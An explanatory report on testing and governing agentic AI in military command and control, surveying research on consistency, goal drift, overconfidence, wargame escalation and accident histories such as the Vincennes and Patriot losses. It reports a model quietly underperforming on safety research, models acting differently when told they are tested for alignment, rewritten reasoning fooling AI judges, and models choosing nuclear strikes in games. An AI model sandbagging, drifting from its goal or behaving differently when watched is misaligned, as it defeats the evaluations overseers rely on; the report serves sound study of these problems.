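Armed forces promise to test agents before using them, as the US did when it launched its Agent Network in June 2026. Two months later, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues examined whether current testing methods can support such promises. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices assume about the system being tested, and identified eight assumptions that hold less well for agents.

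| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | One test case can stand for a whole class | The agent devises new actions as it works |
| Known inputs | Testers can list what the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources |
| Fixed connections | The system keeps the tools and databases it had in the test | The agent can gain tools and sub-agents later |
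| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same throughout | The agent can reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents exchange free-form text that no specification covers |
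| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agent is opaque, fast and changeable |

To justify fielding a system, testers need a claim about it, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part when the system is an agent. A tester may have excellent data on how an agent behaved in March, but little basis for predicting how it will behave in June, after it has stored three months of its own conclusions. Evidence about individual agents also may not apply to a group. In one experiment the review cites, two models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's requests, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time.

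The review infers most of these weaknesses from how agents and test methods work and includes no tests of its own. Classified programmes may already have solved some of them. But other researchers have measured several of the weaknesses directly.

### Two staffs, two plans

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent helps plan a campaign over an extended period. Two staffs give it the same problem and receive different options, although neither has made a mistake. The agent may also take longer to answer one staff than the other. Officers can judge each plan on its merits, but to judge the agent they need to know how widely its plans vary. Two neighbouring battalions using such an agent could each receive a sound plan that relies on the other to guard the same ford, leaving it unguarded.

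For tasks with a clear right answer, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. They then average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64 on that task, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, so consistency is only useful alongside accuracy.

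Even very capable models are inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

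Some of that drop comes from repetition alone, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. This finding matters more to a command post, because an agent that reads drone footage would depend on visual perception.

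*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that the same agent often completes a long, specialised task in some runs but not in others, and that comparing agents reliably takes about five runs of each. Five runs are too few to find rare failures, though. An agent that fails once in 20 attempts has about a 77% chance of passing all five.

### Long tasks and unfamiliar conditions

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, it will complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Agents repair some of their mistakes, including about half of those that *When to Intervene?* analysed. If the agent in this example repaired half of its errors, its chance of success would rise to about 61%.

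In practice, one mistake often causes the next. An agent that misplaces a bridge on its map may plan a route, a timetable and a fuel delivery around the wrong location. Richard and colleagues warn that testers who treat these errors as independent will be too confident in their results.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing something that should not affect the agent's answer. They might rename a database field, make a tool time out or reword an instruction. They then divide the new success rate by the old one, so a score of 1 means that the change did not lower the success rate. The tests cover accidental faults and deliberately leave out attacks, so an agent that scores well may still fail when an enemy disguises a minelayer as a trawler.

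Agents can also have difficulty when the outcome depends on an opponent's choices. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited force among several contests without knowing how their opponents will divide theirs. People beat the strategies that language models produced. The most successful people concentrated their forces in five contests but still sent smaller forces to four others. The models' allocations were often plausible but less suited to how opponents actually played. A staff that asked an agent to divide its companies among several crossings could likewise receive a plausible plan that is poorly suited to what the enemy does.

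### Initiative or drift

In another of the review's scenarios, an agent coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and reorders priorities as the situation changes, without being asked. Reordering priorities is a form of control, so the agent gains decision rights that nobody decided to give it.

The agent might reorder priorities because new intelligence has arrived, as the staff wants it to, or because it has misread the commander's intent. Both can produce the same output, and each change gives new tasks to the headquarters below, which spreads the uncertainty. Suppose the agent moves both drones from the bridge to the ford. It may have good reason to expect an attack there, or it may have started to treat finding vehicles as the goal and stopped taking the convoy into account. The second case is an example of goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned objective.

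Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. They told agents to maximise profit, then sent them news and messages that urged them to cut emissions instead. At each step, they calculated

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *B*) / *T*,

where *G* is the money in investments that serve the assigned goal, *B* is the money in investments that work against it and *T* is the total budget. Drift is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if none does.

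GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its assigned goal, while the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An agent that takes over with the previous watch's log could therefore repeat that watch's mistakes.

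In another test, agents had to cut emissions for up to 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit on their own. Most of the newer models recognised when to switch, but some did not fully follow the new goal. When the newer models took over partway through from GPT-4o-mini, they typically put new money into profitable investments but kept the old environmental ones. In the forest fire, an agent that behaved this way would send new crews to evacuate people but leave its tankers pouring water on the old target.

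Some of the failures came from how the instructions were worded. GPT-5-mini did much better when told explicitly that the budget included existing investments. The tests were small, with ten runs per experiment, and used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better. A further test, in a simulated emergency room, shows how hard it is to define drift. The agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, so putting the sickest first counted as drift, though many people would call it good judgement.

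A supervisor would struggle to catch drift as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A check at the end can reveal it, but perhaps only after the agent has wasted much effort.

An agent can also keep its assigned goal but put less effort into it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and linked the drop in quality to the model's ethical doubts.

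### What agents know about their own limits

The frigate's agent was useful because it recognised that none of its procedures fitted the unknown aircraft. Current agents often fail to recognise when a task is beyond them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. If a command post told such an agent to call an officer whenever its confidence fell below 70%, the agent would rarely call, even though it failed at most of its tasks.

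Agents tended to be better at telling likely successes from likely failures before they started than when they reviewed their finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Their estimates were most accurate when the researchers told them to look for bugs. Estimating confidence from outside the agent may also help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, describes a simple model that does this using signs from an agent's whole run. The model beat existing methods on eight benchmarks.

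Agents can misjudge other agents too. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* describes a test in which agents could use a specialist model that was worse than they were at astronomy questions. They rarely declined to use it. They may have assumed that a specialist must know better, or may never have compared its answers with their own. Giving agents better information raised their scores more than any other change and made their estimates of their own performance more accurate. Preparing data carefully may therefore help agents recognise their limits as well as perform better.

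### Language models in wargames

Wargames test agents on decisions closer to a commander's. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models, which are now several generations old, were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

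In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could be different. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents made its chosen actions more extreme.

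Time pressure appeared to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaves when time is short.

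Recognising a risk did not reliably make the models more cautious. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of playing out a crisis. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers gave every version of each scenario to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

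This is far below Payne's figures, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the gap arises because a game has many turns, but a 2% chance per turn would add up to only about 28% over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest probably comes from differences in the scenarios and from having an opponent that also escalates. A model's answers to single questions are therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a long crisis.

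Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could score this low, since one that gives its usual answer 85% of the time will repeat it five times in a row only 44% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, however, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options before each run, which may have added to the variation. They had no human answers for comparison, and experts might also answer inconsistently. Still, a commander who asks a model once and is advised to threaten a nuclear strike cannot tell that another run might have advised restraint.

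Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of those answers, so consistency did not guarantee caution. The models chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10%). This gap may reflect real differences in strategy or associations from training, but the study's results don't show which.

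Other ways of framing a crisis also change how models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion.

Testing itself may influence how models respond. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half the trials, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings on average.

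The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. The main reason was that the models gave less weight to success and public support; not all of them gave more weight to civilian casualties. Few military tests would include such a blunt sentence, and Chupilkin did not test subtler cues. But if an agent can recognise an exercise from its artificial place names or tidy reports, its behaviour there might not reliably predict how it would behave in a war.

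### Skill without reliability

AI can fail in these ways and still be very capable. Kelly and colleagues point out that it has performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a programming contest and helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In DASH 3, the best tool's plans were valid about twice as often as the human planners'. A commander who rejected agents for being inconsistent might therefore rely on people who are wrong more often.

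Variation between plans is not always a fault. Two good human staffs would probably produce different plans too, and a commander who asks for several courses of action wants them to differ. An agent that produced the same plan every time would be easier for an enemy to predict.

Success in mathematics depends partly on being able to check the result. Suppose an agent solves a problem in half its attempts. Five independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 97% of the time, and a perfect checker will identify it. Without a checker, someone who picks an attempt at random will still be wrong half the time. Some military questions can be checked fairly well, such as whether a truck has enough fuel for a route or whether two aircraft will need the same airspace. No comparable check can confirm that a plan is based on a correct understanding of the enemy's intentions. Agents' strongest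 results therefore support giving them work that the staff can check more than they support letting them judge what kind of situation the staff faces.

### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims that an agent is reliable, but that testers could support narrower claims as their methods mature. A narrower claim might be that the agent works in a particular role under stated conditions, which would make bounded autonomy testable. Makers of self-driving cars already do this by listing the roads, speeds and weather their vehicles can handle, but an enemy's behaviour is much harder to list.

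Testers can judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer, since an agent may give an order it had no authority to give and still produce a good plan. Using another AI as the judge would save time, but the agent's stated reasoning can mislead it. In one study the review cites, rewriting that reasoning without changing the agent's actions raised the rate at which AI judges wrongly passed its work by up to 90%.

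For the most serious actions, software can check a rule before the agent acts. For example, it could block any order to move the unit protecting the main attack unless an officer has approved it. Software can enforce a precise rule like this, but not one as vague as "protect civilians". Testers can also run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point and report how much its results vary, which would at least warn the two staffs to compare plans.

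Some evidence of an agent's reliability can come only from use. A staff could keep a frozen copy of the agent it tested, feed it a sample of live information and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. If the answers increasingly differed, the staff would know that the agent in service had changed, but not whether it had learned something useful or drifted. Nobody has established how large a difference should trigger a new test, and many of these methods are recent proposals that nobody has tried in a command post. Richard and colleagues therefore want test results to have an expiry date and a named authority to be accountable for the remaining uncertainty.

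### The agent without its team

The review identifies human supervision as a problem but does not assess it. Assessing it would require experiments on people, and researchers can't tell whether an officer relies on an agent too much until they know how reliable the agent is.

Testing an agent alone measures its accuracy, but not how many of its errors an officer will catch or how many of its correct answers the officer will overturn. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time when tested alone. The first fails only on images taken at night, and the second fails at random. Officers can learn to check the first agent's answers on night images and trust the rest, but they would have to check everything from the second.

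Introducing an agent also changes how people work. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the agent effectively makes the decisions, regardless of the written procedure. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. An agent that coordinates supply and operations may also replace the conversations in which two officers would have noticed that they had planned for different timings.

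Researchers could test this using the scenario with two staffs. They would give neighbouring staffs the same problem and the same agent, let them receive conflicting plans, and see whether anyone notices the conflict before the units move.

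## Fielded systems, official rules and accident reports

Armed forces are giving their staffs autonomous agents without waiting for experimental results. They divide control through written rules, and outsiders mostly learn how those rules work in practice when something goes wrong. The best-known rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and covers autonomy in weapons.

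### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sorts weapons by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. If an operator can watch and stop it, it is operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

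The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. A unit can therefore change a weapon's category by changing its own procedures. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack while an operator supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve or abort each attack.

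A commander who decides where, when and for how long to switch on a ship's defensive gun may have exercised enough human judgment without approving each shot, although those decisions are mostly command. The directive is more specific about control. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Its display must show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. The requirement to stop or ask gives the weapon a default action when it reaches the limits of its authority, which the uncrewed ambulance in Hepworth and colleagues' story lacked.

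Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they reach units. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. No type of weapon is banned outright, although Lawfare says many people, even inside the department, believe some are.

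The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not clarifying the term, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the key phrase had not changed. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. That is a fair reason not to set one level for both missile defence and a firefight in a village. But two reviewers could disagree about whether the frigate officer, who has twenty seconds and only the agent's label to go on, exercises appropriate judgment, and the phrase would not help them settle it.

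The directive also does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. An agent that merges radar data or writes courses of action can fall outside it, even if its output largely determines what the weapons do.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain therefore rules out a class of weapon in principle, whereas the US only reviews it. However, the ministry accepts setting a weapon's operating parameters as a form of involvement, so a British weapon and a US one could work in exactly the same way. Van Diggelen and colleagues' distinction between prior and real-time control would separate human involvement before an operation from involvement during it more clearly than either government's wording does.

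### The 2026 dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. In DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego objects to the short deadline. He warns that hastily fielded weapons could hit US or allied troops, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such a strike to make a host country restrict US use of its bases.

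An article in Just Security argues that the Pentagon should keep its categories but tighten them, particularly the phrase "specific target group". Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets. Tanks that drive at 30 km/h for 20 minutes can be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain vehicles nobody has looked at. An operator's selection becomes outdated, as an agent's map does, so adding a limit on time and area to the definition would be more useful than adding another adjective.

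*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), argues for a wider definition. It holds that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones, so the directive should cover that software too. This describes well where control is going, but the proposal contains two different tests. The formal definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The explanation is looser and covers any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". An agent that proposes a target for an officer to approve meets only the looser test. Taken literally, that test would also cover software that schedules fuel for the aircraft.

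Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's draft that would extend the rules from action to advice, covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft would cover the agent's label on the frigate. It might also cover a weather forecast, so reviewers would need a way to rank decisions by importance, such as Lundberg and Johansson's levels.

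The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it tries to spell out what human judgment requires: an operator who can supervise and stop the system, a fallback to manual control, enough monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. An inspector could check for these features more easily than for "appropriate" judgment. But an officer could have a stop button and all the data and still not have time to use either. The draft would also forbid AI to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. For testing, it relies on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Liang was uncertain whether the draft would finally pass.

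A separate dispute concerns the companies that make the agents. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented and coercive. The White House memorandum then required that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

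The developer therefore also affects how control is divided between operators and agents. Its safeguards limit what an agent is allowed to do. No commander chose these limits, and a commander needs to know about them before an operation starts. Some may also reflect limits on what the agent is able to do, which the developer may understand better than the customer.

### Announced plans and observed practice

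The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 launched Agent Network, one of its "pace-setting projects", to develop agents for battle management and decision support. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on the tool and on persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents. If agents generate the options, the commander still makes the final choice, but a list of ways to strike a depot may omit the option of not striking it.

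The speed is an aim, and an aim is not evidence of how often commanders reject or change what the agents offer.

Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports how Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the general in charge of the US Army's cyber agents, described their use at a conference in October. Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides, for each task, whether an agent may continue without human intervention. Every agent has the same work role as a person, with training to match, and checks in with the human team every day. Eubank said that, for now, all the agents' work has a human in the loop.

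Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to cyber tools, so the board itself has to make the kind of decision that senior officials make about weapons. Its method has advantages: permission covers a single task and follows a period of observation, and the people who grant it are not under fire. In Hollnagel's terms, they can exercise strategic control over how control is divided between operators and agents.

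The speed of the agents makes "in the loop" harder to interpret. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in would cover about three months of an officer's work, and a person could review only a sample or a summary. Eubank also described the agents as learning and growing. If they change after the board has approved them, the approval needs an expiry date, as test results do.

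In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates and own every authority and risk, and that units should qualify agents on real mission tasks because their abilities are uneven. One model solved a 30-hour robotics problem in all six attempts but failed twice on a task that takes ten seconds. This unevenness supports the Army's practice of granting permission for one task at a time. Nichols's own experience of commanding agents is less persuasive because it comes from running them as a hobby.

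The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A new combatant command needs a law, but the officials who signed the memo say that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command.

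The mission in the memo is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Under the Senate committee's draft, the command would train forces and develop doctrine, but other combatant commands would use its systems in combat. If so, it will influence how people and agents divide control mainly through that training and doctrine, and other commanders will face the consequences.

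CSIS reports that a typical drone strike by either side in the war in Ukraine involves a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. That is three to six people for one small drone, or a fan-out well below one.

Weapons with more autonomy exist, but claims about them conflict. CSIS states in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security says more cautiously that the Russian drone in question, the V2U, can "reportedly" select and engage targets by itself. A drone's ability to choose a target also doesn't show how often its users let it do so.

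### The Vincennes, 1988

Accident investigations describe control in far more detail. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US investigation, which compared the crew's accounts with the data the ship's computers had recorded.

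| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | A military code linked to F-14 fighters | A civilian code |

The airliner took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis tracked the aircraft and the crew had to identify it. An operator picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground at the airport, and word spread through the control room that the airliner was a fighter. When somebody suggested it might be a commercial flight, the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgment. The crew sent radio warnings but got no answer, and Rogers fired at 10:24.

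People therefore had control at every important level, from deciding what kind of situation they faced to turning the firing key. The important limits were also human. Rogers had under four minutes, during a gun battle, between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Aegis had worked as designed, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired when he did if he had relied only on its data.

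Giving the machine more authority might not have prevented the shootdown, because Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. If it had been set to fire automatically at any unidentified aircraft that came close enough from that direction, it could still have shot down the airliner, perhaps sooner.

A smaller change looks more promising. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read numbers off a small screen and work out under pressure whether they were rising or falling. In Lundberg and Johansson's terms, Rogers was making a decision about frames, but he depended on other people to tell him the physical fact he most needed, whether the aircraft was climbing. A display that showed the climb beside the track might have led the crew to abandon the story they had formed. Software that monitored people, as Fitts and colleagues had proposed in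 1951, might have done the same by raising an alarm when an officer reported a descent that the radar contradicted.

The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby but not in the gun battle, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that the battle affected how the *Vincennes* crew read their data more than any shortage of data did, but one comparison can't establish a cause, since the two captains differed in other ways.

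### The Patriot losses, 2003

Patriot is a US system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard.

On 23 March the software at one battery classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered missiles from anywhere in the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew knew little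 about what else was in the sky.

The crew had the right to decide, but the engineers who wrote the classification rules had largely determined the decision years earlier. The crew could check the software's label only against the identification signal, and the lack of a signal seemed to confirm the label. The software had a poor model of that war, and the crew had neither the time nor the information to notice.

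A different default might well have saved the Tornado. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting would have let it hit the radar and perhaps the crew. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the context of the war, specifically how many such missiles the enemy has, rather than on the crew's skill.

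Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. Nobody had adjusted Patriot's balance between false alarms and missed threats for the war in Iraq, where it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many sorties, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000 would still make about four such mistakes.

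The second loss shows that a partial correction can fail. After the Tornado loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby. On 2 April the software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In this account, the order was only to prepare the launchers, but doing so met the system's last condition for firing, without anyone deciding to fire at that moment.

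In manual mode, a person would have had to approve the launch against the false track, but might still have done so because the screen showed an incoming missile and the operators' training encouraged them to trust the system. A second source of information would have helped the crew more, as the Defense Science Board also implied when it criticised how poorly the batteries shared data with the rest of the force.

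Both the *Vincennes* and the Patriots were defending people against attacks that might have come within minutes. Directive 3000.09 now exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, including supervised ones used for this purpose, though they must still pass ordinary testing. The exemption makes sense given the urgency, but some of the best-documented failures of shared control happened in this kind of work.

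### The Iran campaign, 2026

Much less is documented about Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that was under way by 28 February 2026. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that the military used many AI decision-support systems in the war, for example to plan strikes. He says planners used to ask software how to hit a single target, a task he calls fairly simple, and now also ask it what to attack and with which weapons. That would move software from carrying out a plan to helping set its aims. Clark is an outside analyst and does not describe who decided what in any particular strike.

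Public debate has connected AI targeting with a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The use of AI in planning across a campaign does not prove that it proposed this target, mistook the school for something else, or gave an answer that an officer relied on. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that weak governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The lawmakers were raising a concern and seeking an investigation, so their letter can't be treated as a finding.

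To trace how control was divided at Minab, investigators would need to establish who or what put the building on a target list, how old the information was, who checked it and for how long, and who approved the strike. Without those facts, nobody can say which limit mattered or whether dividing control differently would have saved the school.

The answer depends on the facts. If an old record listed the building as military, an officer and an agent relying on that record would both have approved it as a target, and only a new source of information would have helped. If software chose the building and an officer approved it in seconds, more time for each check might have prevented the strike. If people chose it without AI, the division of control between people and agents was not the cause, and an agent that compared the target list with recent photographs might have caught the error.

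### Whether people can keep up with the targets

Critics of AI targeting argue, without relying on Minab, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Witnesses told Congress this on 16 September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Clark adds that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check each other as they work. Software that does the same job may produce an answer that reflects their concerns, but an officer can hardly see how it reached that answer.

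Suppose software proposes 200 targets a day, and checking one properly against independent sources takes 45 minutes. Checking them all would take 150 hours, which would require about 19 officers working eight hours each. A staff of six could spend only about 14 minutes on each target, though every strike would still have a human approval on record.

The official reply is partly about responsibility. The White House memorandum makes commanders at every level accountable and calls for that accountability to keep pace with AI. It also argues that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Eubank's assurance that a human safeguards all the agents' work is part of the same defence, though he was speaking of cyber operations, not air strikes.

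Accountability doesn't answer the objection, because being held responsible afterwards doesn't help an officer with 14 minutes per target check any better. The claim about precision is more substantial, because software could compare every target with a list of schools and hospitals without getting tired, and people working without AI also hit the wrong buildings. Testing that claim would require comparing civilian deaths in similar strikes planned with and without AI.

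A better argument for AI targeting is that fast proposals don't force anyone to strike fast. A commander can limit the day's strikes to the number the staff can check. This is much easier in a planned bombing campaign than in missile defence, because a building will normally still be there the next day. The commander might reserve quick approval for targets that will move, such as missile launchers, and accept that some will get away.

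That reply works only if commanders set such a limit and keep to it when superiors want more targets destroyed. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily, and that loosening them in time will be the challenge. CSIS goes further and warns that indefinite caution also carries risks, because Russia learns from every engagement. Both arguments support revising a limit in light of evidence, but neither shows that the staff can do without one.

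### What case reports leave out

Accident reports can't show how often a given division of control works, because investigators rarely write about the times a crew doubted a label, waited and let an airliner pass. A reader who knew only such reports might conclude that both people and machines are nearly always wrong. The three deaths in the Patriot incidents are little evidence of how many people the same automatic rules protected.

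Hindsight causes a related problem. We now know that the Tornado's crew would have lived if the battery had waited, but a rule also has to cover the next contact, which may be a missile. The official investigators also belonged to the organisations whose conduct they were judging, and may have had reason to blame an individual, a machine or nobody. On the *Vincennes*, the recorded data limited how far any account could depart from the facts, but few accidents leave such a clear record.

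For current systems, secrecy is the larger obstacle. According to DefenseScoop, the department discloses little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 and does not discuss specific weapons. Outsiders see announcements, speeches and leaked memos, which describe agents as fast and people as always in charge, and they occasionally learn of an accident. None of these sources shows routine use of the systems, which would teach a commander the most about how to divide control.

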